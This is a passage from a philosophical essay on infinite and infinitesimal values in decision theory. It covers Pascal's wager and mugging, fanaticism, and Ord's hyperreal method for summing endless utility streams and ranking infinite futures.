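Chen and Rubio use surreal numbers to compare several gods at once. In their example, Zeus gives his followers ω and everyone else −ω. Athena gives everyone ω. Apollo gives atheists ω and everyone else −ω. If there is no god, every way of life is worth 100. With ∞ in place of ω, most of the sums would be undefined, but the surreal sums are straightforward:

| Credence in Zeus, Athena, Apollo and no god | Follow Zeus | Be an atheist |
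|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 10 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1ω + 50 | 0.3ω + 50 |

The best choice depends on the credences, so Pascal's wager doesn't remove the need to weigh the evidence. The sizes of the rewards matter too. If Apollo's reward for atheists is infinitely larger than every other payoff, atheism is best at any positive real credence in Apollo, even one in a trillion. An infinitesimal credence can prevent this. If the credence in Apollo is the reciprocal of his reward, the reward adds only 1 to the expected value of atheism, and following Zeus is again best in the first row.

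A finite but very large reward would give similar results in many of these cases. Chen and Rubio argue for infinite rewards with the example of Theresa, who has a credence of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra. Each god offers his followers an afterlife worth ω. Following Odin is better by 0.2ω, so no sum of money could persuade her to switch, even if she values every extra dollar equally. If the afterlife had a finite value, a large enough sum would persuade her. Chen and Rubio admit that their theory can't describe someone who always refuses money to bet against the evidence. If Theresa's credences differed by only 1/ω, for example, any payment worth more than 1 would persuade her to switch.

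### Evidence and Bayes' rule

An infinitesimal credence is very hard to revise. Bayes' rule says how a credence in a hypothesis H should change after evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Since P(E given H) is at most 1, the new credence in H is at most P(H)/P(E). If P(H) is 1/ω and P(E) is one in a billion, the new credence is at most 1,000,000,000/ω, which is still infinitesimal. The new credence remains infinitesimal for any evidence whose probability is not infinitesimal.

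Suppose a sceptic with credence 1/ω in God sees the stars rearrange themselves into a verse of scripture. As long as she gives some positive real probability to hallucinating such a thing, her credence in God remains infinitesimal. Regularity was supposed to keep her open to evidence, but in practice she is hardly more open to it than if her credence were zero.

The infinite lottery has the same problem. Someone certain that the announcement is accurate can learn that ticket 7 won, because the announcement of ticket 7 was itself infinitesimally likely. But if a newspaper has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly printing 7, reading that ticket 7 won leaves her almost certain that it did not.

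The rule also works in the other direction. In Chen and Rubio's second example of an infinitesimal credence, Blaise has a ticket to salvation and won't sell it at any price. After seeing a great deal of evidence that the ticket is a fake, he would sell it but still not give it away. Its value to him has fallen from infinite to finite, so his credence that it is genuine must have fallen by an infinite factor. That requires evidence with only an infinitesimal chance of appearing if the ticket is genuine, and no ordinary body of evidence is that strong.

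### Pascal's mugging

Huge payoffs cause trouble even when they are finite. Eliezer Yudkowsky described Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Hájek and Jackson retell a version that Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return. Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The offer's expected value is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

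Hájek and Jackson add that Pascal faces the same problem without a mugger, since any stranger in a stadium might have the same powers and reward an unexpected gift. Hiller and Hansen reply that for every possible mugger who rewards handing over the wallet, another rewards keeping it. The two possibilities cancel only if Pascal finds them almost equally likely. With these figures, a difference of 10⁻¹⁸ between the two probabilities, one percent of his original credence, changes the expected value by as much as the wallet is worth.

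An infinitesimal credence would protect Pascal from every finite offer. If his credence is 1/ω, the mugger's promise of 10¹⁸ days is worth 10¹⁸/ω days, which is less than a second, and so is any larger finite promise. But the mugger can offer an infinite reward instead. At that credence, a promise of 2ω days is worth two days, and a promise of ω² days is worth ω days. Pascal could respond by lowering his credence further as the offers rise. He could also do this with real numbers, for instance by giving a promise of N days a credence of at most 1/N². He would then not need infinitesimals for finite offers.

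It is also hard to see what would justify an infinitesimal credence in a finite claim. The mugger's promise is extremely unlikely, but it is not one of infinitely many equally likely tickets. Even if Pascal imagines an endless list of amounts the mugger might have named, he can give each one a positive real probability, as Oppy's reply to Gale shows. And if Pascal started with an infinitesimal credence and the mugger then turned the street to gold, Pascal would still have to treat the promise as infinitesimally likely, provided there was a positive real probability that he was dreaming. It is unreasonable to hold a credence that no such demonstration could raise to a positive real number, even though it is sensible to refuse the mugger.

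### Fanaticism

The mugging is an extreme case of fanaticism, the view that for any finite good and any positive real probability, however small, some larger finite good at that probability is better than the first good for certain. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a choice between two donations. One is certain to save 1,000 people from malaria. The other funds speculative research on an unlikely catastrophe and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion people. The second donation saves 100,000 lives in expectation, so it is better if the value of lives saved simply adds up.

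Such reasoning is common in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, and in longtermism, which gives great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. Because the future may contain an enormous number of people, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction looks better than almost anything else one could do.

Hyperreal utilities don't change this comparison, since finite utilities and real probabilities multiply as before. But they add an infinite version of the problem, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of an outcome worth ω is better than the certainty of any finite good, as in the wager. Longtermists face this version if the future might be endless, and *Evaluating the Infinite* uses hyperreal sums to give such futures infinite values.

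Infinite losses work the same way. Anthony Kenny argued in 1985 that worldwide nuclear war would have negative infinite utility, and others have wanted to ban DNA research in case it produces a bacterium that wipes out humanity. If extinction has utility −ω rather than −∞, the policy with the lower chance of extinction correctly ranks higher. But lowering that chance by one in a trillion is then worth more than saving any finite number of lives.

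Some philosophers avoid all this by putting an upper limit on utility. If nothing can be worth more than 10¹⁰ happy days, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance is worth at most a millionth of a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every way of rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks. Suppose someone can save 1,000 lives for certain, and is offered a 99 percent chance of saving ten times as many instead. Further swaps follow, each multiplying the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 917 of them the chance is below 1 in 10,000. If she accepts every swap and has transitive preferences, she must prefer the tiny chance to the certainty. To avoid this, she must give up transitivity or refuse some swap, turning down a tenfold gain because of a slight drop in the odds. Beckstead and Thomas find that much caution implausible.

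Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds its consequences easier to live with than those of rejecting it. Jeffrey Russell builds on both arguments and finds the situation unstable, because some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it. But no finite number of swaps brings the chance down to an infinitesimal, so the argument from swaps gives no reason to gamble on infinitesimal chances.

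Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Nicholas Smith defends a version of this, on which every gamble has some probability below which a rational agent may ignore outcomes. But it is hard to say where the threshold should be. If it is one in a million, each ticket's chance of winning a raffle with two million tickets falls below it, although one of them will win. Discounting also violates independence, because someone who prefers one prize to another will be indifferent between them when their chances are small enough. Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount can be led to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

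An agent could set a less arbitrary threshold by rounding every hyperreal probability to the nearest real number, which turns infinitesimals into zero and leaves real probabilities unchanged. Finite raffles would not cause a problem, because finitely many infinitesimals never add up to a positive real number. Rene would no longer have a reason to take the free lottery ticket, but that may be a minor drawback. However, Pascal's credence in the mugger is 10⁻¹⁶, a real number, so rounding doesn't change it and he still hands over his wallet.

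## Are hyperreal values arbitrary, and can they still rank infinite futures?

So far salvation has been worth ω, but the hyperreals contain many other infinite numbers, and Pascal gave no reason to prefer this one. Hájek and Bartha both complained that giving salvation one particular infinite value is arbitrary. Herzberg replies that decision theory always leaves this kind of freedom in assigning utilities. Utilities have no natural unit or zero point, so multiplying all of them by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes no preference.

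This reply works for the simplest version of the wager. Suppose salvation is the only infinite outcome, its utility is U, and all probabilities are real. Every gamble is then worth pU plus a finite amount, where p is the chance of salvation. The gamble with the higher p is better, and if two gambles have the same p, the one with the larger finite amount is better. The ranking is the same for any infinite U, including ω, ω/2 and ω².

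With infinitesimal probabilities, the choice of infinite value for U matters. Given the earlier payoffs of 10 and 20 and a probability of 1/ω that God exists, not wagering is better when U is ω, but wagering is better when U is ω². Rescaling can't remove this difference. Multiplying every utility by ω turns ω into ω², but it also turns 10 and 20 into 10ω and 20ω, so not wagering is still better. The only rescaling that keeps 10 and 20 fixed multiplies by 1 and adds 0, which leaves ω unchanged. How many times better salvation is than an earthly good therefore depends on what someone values, not on the choice of scale.

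A person's preferences could determine which infinite value to assign to salvation, but hardly anyone has settled preferences about infinitesimal chances of it. For everyone else the exact value is arbitrary, though this doesn't matter as long as there is only one infinite outcome and its probability is a real number.

### The choice of an infinitesimal probability

Herzberg's reply does not work for probabilities, because their scale has fixed ends at 0 and 1. Alexander Pruss argued in 2021 that infinitesimal probabilities are still arbitrary, since other infinitesimals would always do equally well. For example, every hyperreal probability is a real number plus an infinitesimal correction, which may be zero or negative. Suppose we double all the corrections and leave the real parts alone. The probabilities of two separate events still add up, every possible event still has a positive probability,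 and the more probable of any two events remains more probable. If there are finitely many prizes, all with real values, the ranking of gambles also stays the same. But each ticket in the fair infinite lottery now has probability 2/ω instead of 1/ω, so a ticket for a prize worth ω is worth 2 instead of 1.

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers can rule out this replacement, because their theory derives each ticket's probability from finite samples. But the choice of samples is then arbitrary. Each ticket has probability 1/ω if the samples grow by one ticket at a time, and 1/(2ω) if they are the first two tickets, the first four, and so on. In either case, if one of the first three tickets won, the probability that it was ticket 1 is one-third.

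One reply to Timothy Williamson's argument about endless coin tosses is that infinitesimal chances make sense only within one model. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* suggests specifying the model by taking the chance that a coin has landed heads on every toss up to time t and evaluating it at t = ω. For one toss per unit of time, starting at time 1, the result is 1/2^ω. If the tosses start at time 2, the result is twice as large, so Williamson's two series no longer have to be equally likely to come up all heads. The method needs a zero and a unit for time, and Ord proposes the Big Bang and the Planck time, a tiny unit from physics. This gives definite answers, but it is odd that the chance of an endless run of heads should depend on how long after the Big Bang someone starts tossing.

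Kenny Easwaran objected in 2014 to hyperreal credences in general. He argued that their defenders assume every distinction must appear as a numerical difference. A theory with real probabilities can already distinguish an impossible event from a possible one with probability 0, because they are different events. He also argued that hyperreal credences can differ in ways that no one's beliefs do. For example, it is hard to see what in a person's mind could make her credence 1/ω rather than 1/(ω + 1).

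There are also many systems of hyperreals and no canonical one, as Wenmackers notes in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*. Herzberg points out that set theorists can define a particular system. But defining the system doesn't determine which of its infinitesimals is the chance that ticket 7 wins. Easwaran's objection therefore seems right about exact values. Infinitesimals can still be useful for comparing unlikely events, since Pruss's replacement preserved those comparisons.

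### Adding up an endless future

The wager has one indivisible infinite prize, but the value of an endless future comes from infinitely many finite parts, which give us something to calculate it from. Economists represent such a future as a stream of utilities, one for each period or generation. The streams 1, 1, 1, ... and 2, 2, 2, ... both have the ordinary sum ∞, although the second is better in every period. Many economists avoid this problem by discounting, which means giving later utilities less and less weight so that the total stays finite. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible".

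Ord instead adds up the terms as far as position ω. The result is the sequence of the stream's running totals, read as a hyperreal number. In the table, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number.

| Stream | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, ... | 2, 4, 6, 8, ... | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, ... | 0, 1, 2, 3, ... | ω − 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | 1, 3, 6, 10, ... | ω(ω + 1)/2 |
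| 1 in periods 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2, ... | ⌊√ω⌋ |

Adding 7 to one period raises the value by 7, and adding 7 to every period raises it by 7ω. The method therefore satisfies two conditions that economists often impose:

- **Strong Pareto.** If one stream is at least as good as another in every period and better in some period, it is better overall.
- **Finite Anonymity.** Reordering finitely many periods makes no difference to the value of a stream.

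The last row of the table corresponds in practice to the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 suggestion that a civilisation could live forever on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods between spells of activity. On Ord's method, this future may be worth only about log ω, which is infinite but smaller than any real fraction of ω. It may therefore be worth far less than a future without hibernation, although both contain infinitely many years of conscious life.

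### Sums that depend on the ultrafilter

The value of some streams depends on which free ultrafilter is chosen. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. If the ultrafilter counts the set of odd positions as large, the sum is ω/2 + ½ and the future is infinitely good. If it counts the set of even positions as large, the sum is −ω/2 and the same future is infinitely bad. Ord notes that if the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets) is true, all ultrafilters of this kind produce hyperreal systems with the same structure. Even then, the same stream can be positive in one system and negative in another.

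Ord describes three ways to proceed. The most cautious is to call such sums undefined, as the standard theory does. The boldest is to pick one ultrafilter, which gives every stream a value. But no one can fully specify the ultrafilter, and Scott Alexander, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics*, notes that the choice is underdetermined. Ord prefers a middle course, in which a claim is determinately true if it holds for every free ultrafilter, determinately false if it holds for none, and otherwise indeterminate. For example, it is determinately true that the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... is not finite and that adding 7 to one of its terms raises the sum by 7, but it is indeterminate whether the sum is positive.

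Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, though he has not found a satisfactory definition of the average. If half the ultrafilters contain the set of odd positions and half contain the set of even positions, the average value of this sum is ¼. Several established methods for divergent series give the same value.

The choice of ω as the stopping point raises a similar problem. Ord compares it to choosing a platinum rod as the standard metre, when any other rod would have done. The comparison works for streams like 1, 1, 1, ..., but not for the alternating sum. If the sum stops at 2ω, only the running totals at positions 2, 4, 6 and so on count, and the sum is worth −ω on every ultrafilter. If it stops at 2ω − 1, only the totals at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on count, and it is worth ω. A different stopping point can therefore settle a question that Ord's middle course leaves open.

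An ethical principle might justify some ultrafilters over others. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, considers a stronger form of anonymity that allows reordering within every block of some fixed length. This makes 1, 0, 1, 0, ... exactly as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, .... An ultrafilter gives this result if, for every whole number, it counts the set of multiples as large. The set of even positions is then large, and the alternating sum is worth −ω/2. But this value depends on where the blocks start, because adding a neutral period to the front of the same stream changes its value to ω/2.

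The claims that are true on every ultrafilter are easier to defend. For comparisons between streams, they coincide with an older rule, the overtaking criterion, which ranks stream x above stream y if x's running total stays above y's from some time onwards. If x overtakes y, its total is higher at all but finitely many times, and that set of times is large under every free ultrafilter. If x does not overtake y, then y's total is at least as high at infinitely many times, and that set is large under some free ultrafilter.

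Ord accepts that someone who only wants to rank streams may as well use the overtaking criterion. He thinks numbers are still worth having, because they express how much better one future is than another and can be used in further calculations. He compares them to π, which mathematicians could avoid by always talking about polygons that come closer and closer to a circle, though this would make mathematics harder. The analogy is a reasonable defense of hyperreal values as a convenient notation, but it gives no reason to trust a verdict that depends on the ultrafilter.

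### Why a complete ranking needs the axiom of choice

Several theorems show why it is hard to rank every pair of streams without an arbitrary choice. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete, transitive rankings with Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity exist, but the proof uses the axiom of choice. This axiom allows one to select a member from each set in any collection of nonempty sets, even without a rule for doing so. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function can represent such a ranking. Hyperreal sums avoid that result because their values need not be real.

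Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that proving a complete ranking of this kind exists requires the axiom of choice or something close to it. Any such ranking gives rise to a set with no well-defined size in the usual theory of measure. Without the axiom of choice, the standard axioms of set theory do not prove that such sets exist, even with the axiom of dependent choice, a weaker principle that is enough for almost all of economics. Zame also concluded that no one can explicitly describe such a ranking.

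Lauwers reached a similar result with streams of zeros and ones. For any infinite list of dates n₁, n₂, n₃, ..., stream A has ones from n₁ until just before n₂, from n₃ until just before n₄, and so on. Stream B has ones in the other stretches, starting at n₂. Deleting n₁ from the list turns A into the old B, and B into the old A without its opening ones. If A ranked below B before, it must now rank above B. If A ranked above B or tied with it, Lauwers shows that deleting other dates produces a list for which A ranks below B. So every infinite list contains infinite lists for which A ranks below B and others for which it does not. The collection of lists for which A ranks below B is therefore called non-Ramsey, and dependent choice is not enough to prove that a non-Ramsey collection exists. Ram Sewak Dubey extended this approach in 2011 to rankings that satisfy only a weaker Pareto condition.

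The hyperreal method is one instance of the general problem. Lauwers builds a complete ranking by comparing running totals on the sets of positions that a free ultrafilter counts as large, and Ord's bold option gives the same ranking. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, proved that complete rankings require more of the axiom of choice than non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets do. This arbitrariness is therefore not unique to the hyperreals, because any rival that satisfies the same two conditions must also leave some pairs unranked or rely on a choice no one can spell out.

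Zame also claimed that any impartial ranking leaves almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, refuted this with a complete ranking that ties two streams only if one is a finite reordering of the other, which almost never happens when the utilities are random. The error does not affect Zame's other theorems, and such a ranking is still impossible to write down.

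Weakening Strong Pareto helps only in special cases. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require one stream to rank above another only if it is never worse and is better in all but finitely many periods. They construct an explicit real-valued function that meets this requirement when the possible utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on. It ranks the stream with fewer periods at utility 1 higher, then the one with fewer at utility 2, and so on, but stops comparing once a level occurs infinitely often. They prove that a real-valued function of this kind exists exactly when the possible utilities contain no subset ordered like the integers. Even the interval from 0 to 1 contains such a subset (..., ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾, ...), so no such function exists for it. Their function also ranks 1, 2, 1, 2, ... equal to 1, 1, 1, ..., since both contain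 infinitely many ones. Ord's method puts the first stream ahead by ⌊ω/2⌋, which seems a better answer.

### Delay, order and place

Ord's method is only partly impartial between periods. Delaying the stream 1, 2, 3, ... by one period gives 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., which is worth ω less. Ord replies that subtracting 1 from every period would produce the same stream, which must be worse by Pareto. Treating some infinite reorderings as equally good would also conflict with Pareto. For example, a stream with a 1 in every second period can be rearranged into one with a 1 in every fourth, but the first stream is better by Pareto.

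Schmied's 2026 response, *A personal update on infinite ethics*, argues that these drawbacks all have one source. Under Cantor's measure, two infinite sets are equal in size if their members can be paired one to one. An infinite reordering is such a pairing, so anyone who wants infinity plus one to exceed infinity should expect reordering to matter. Schmied finds this consequence acceptable and adds that people's intuitions are also unclear in some of the cases that depend on the ultrafilter, such as 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, ... compared with a stream of zeros.

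A reader of Schmied's post replied with a harder example, in which x is 1, −1, 2, −2, ... and y is −1, 1, −2, 2, .... If the even positions are large, both streams are worth 0, but adding a neutral period to the start of each makes x worth ω/2 and y worth −ω/2. If the odd positions are large, the streams differ by an infinite amount before the neutral period is added and tie afterwards. A shared neutral period should not make this difference, especially when the only advantage of x is that its good periods come slightly earlier. The example is a strong reason not to commit to a single ultrafilter, but it does not count against Ord's middle course, which finds no determinate winner in either comparison.

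Adding up utility over space is harder than over time, because a future has a first period but the universe has no obvious centre. Ord starts at a point, lets a cube or sphere grow around it, and adds up the utility inside. With a constant density of utility ρ, a sphere gives (4/3)πρω³. Moving the starting point can change the total. For example, if an endless line has utility 1 per metre to the right of some point and −1 per metre to the left, the total is 0 measured outwards from that point, but 10 measured from five metres to its right. Ord accepts that the method needs much more work before it fits the universe that modern physics describes.

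He also sees no way to apply it to an infinite set of people who have no order in space or time. This matters because the Pareto condition applies to periods or places, and people can move between them. Another reader of Schmied's post objected that one might improve the world by making everyone worse off and moving people around. Suppose people at utility 10 alternate with people at utility 0, for a total of about 5ω. If everyone loses 1 and people are then rearranged so that nine out of every ten places hold someone at utility 9, the total rises to about 8ω, even though everyone is worse off. Anyone who cares about people rather than places should find this hard to accept.

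The method is also hard to extend to streams whose parts are infinite. A stream worth ω in every period should be worth ω × ω, or ω². But the stream 1, 3, 5, ... has the same value, since its running totals are the square numbers, even though it is worth less in every period. Ord suggests expanding a finite region in all dimensions at once instead of adding up one dimension after another.

### Gambles worth more than all their outcomes

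Infinite values can also arise when every possible payoff is finite. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives 2ⁿ units of utility if this happens on toss n. This has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible toss contributes 1 to the expected utility, and the standard total is ∞.

Adding the contribution of each toss in turn would give ω. Ord instead goes through the possible payoffs 1, 2, 3, ... in order. The payoffs 2, 4, 8, ... contribute 1 each and all others contribute nothing, so the running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, .... The gamble is then worth ⌊log₂ω⌋, so it is worth less than any positive real chance of a prize worth ω. The same gamble has two values that differ by an infinite amount, depending on whether the sum goes toss by toss or payoff by payoff.

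Another drawback of Ord's order is that doubling every payoff should double the gamble's value, but the same procedure gives 2⌊log₂ω⌋ − 2. He proposes arranging the outcomes from worst to best and adding up their values over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Doubling every payoff then doubles the total, so this is probably the better definition.

Neither version avoids a final problem, which Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs raised in 2020. Someone who values the gamble at ⌊log₂ω⌋ should be willing to trade a guaranteed good of that value for it. But the gamble is certain to give her a finite payoff, and she will then regret the trade. Any finite value for the gamble would be too low, because a gamble that pays nothing after k tosses is worth k, and the full gamble is better than all of these. One could deny that any guaranteed good can be worth ⌊log₂ω⌋, but endless futures with ever rarer good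 periods seem to have values of that kind. Ord's best guess is that we should give up the principle that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.
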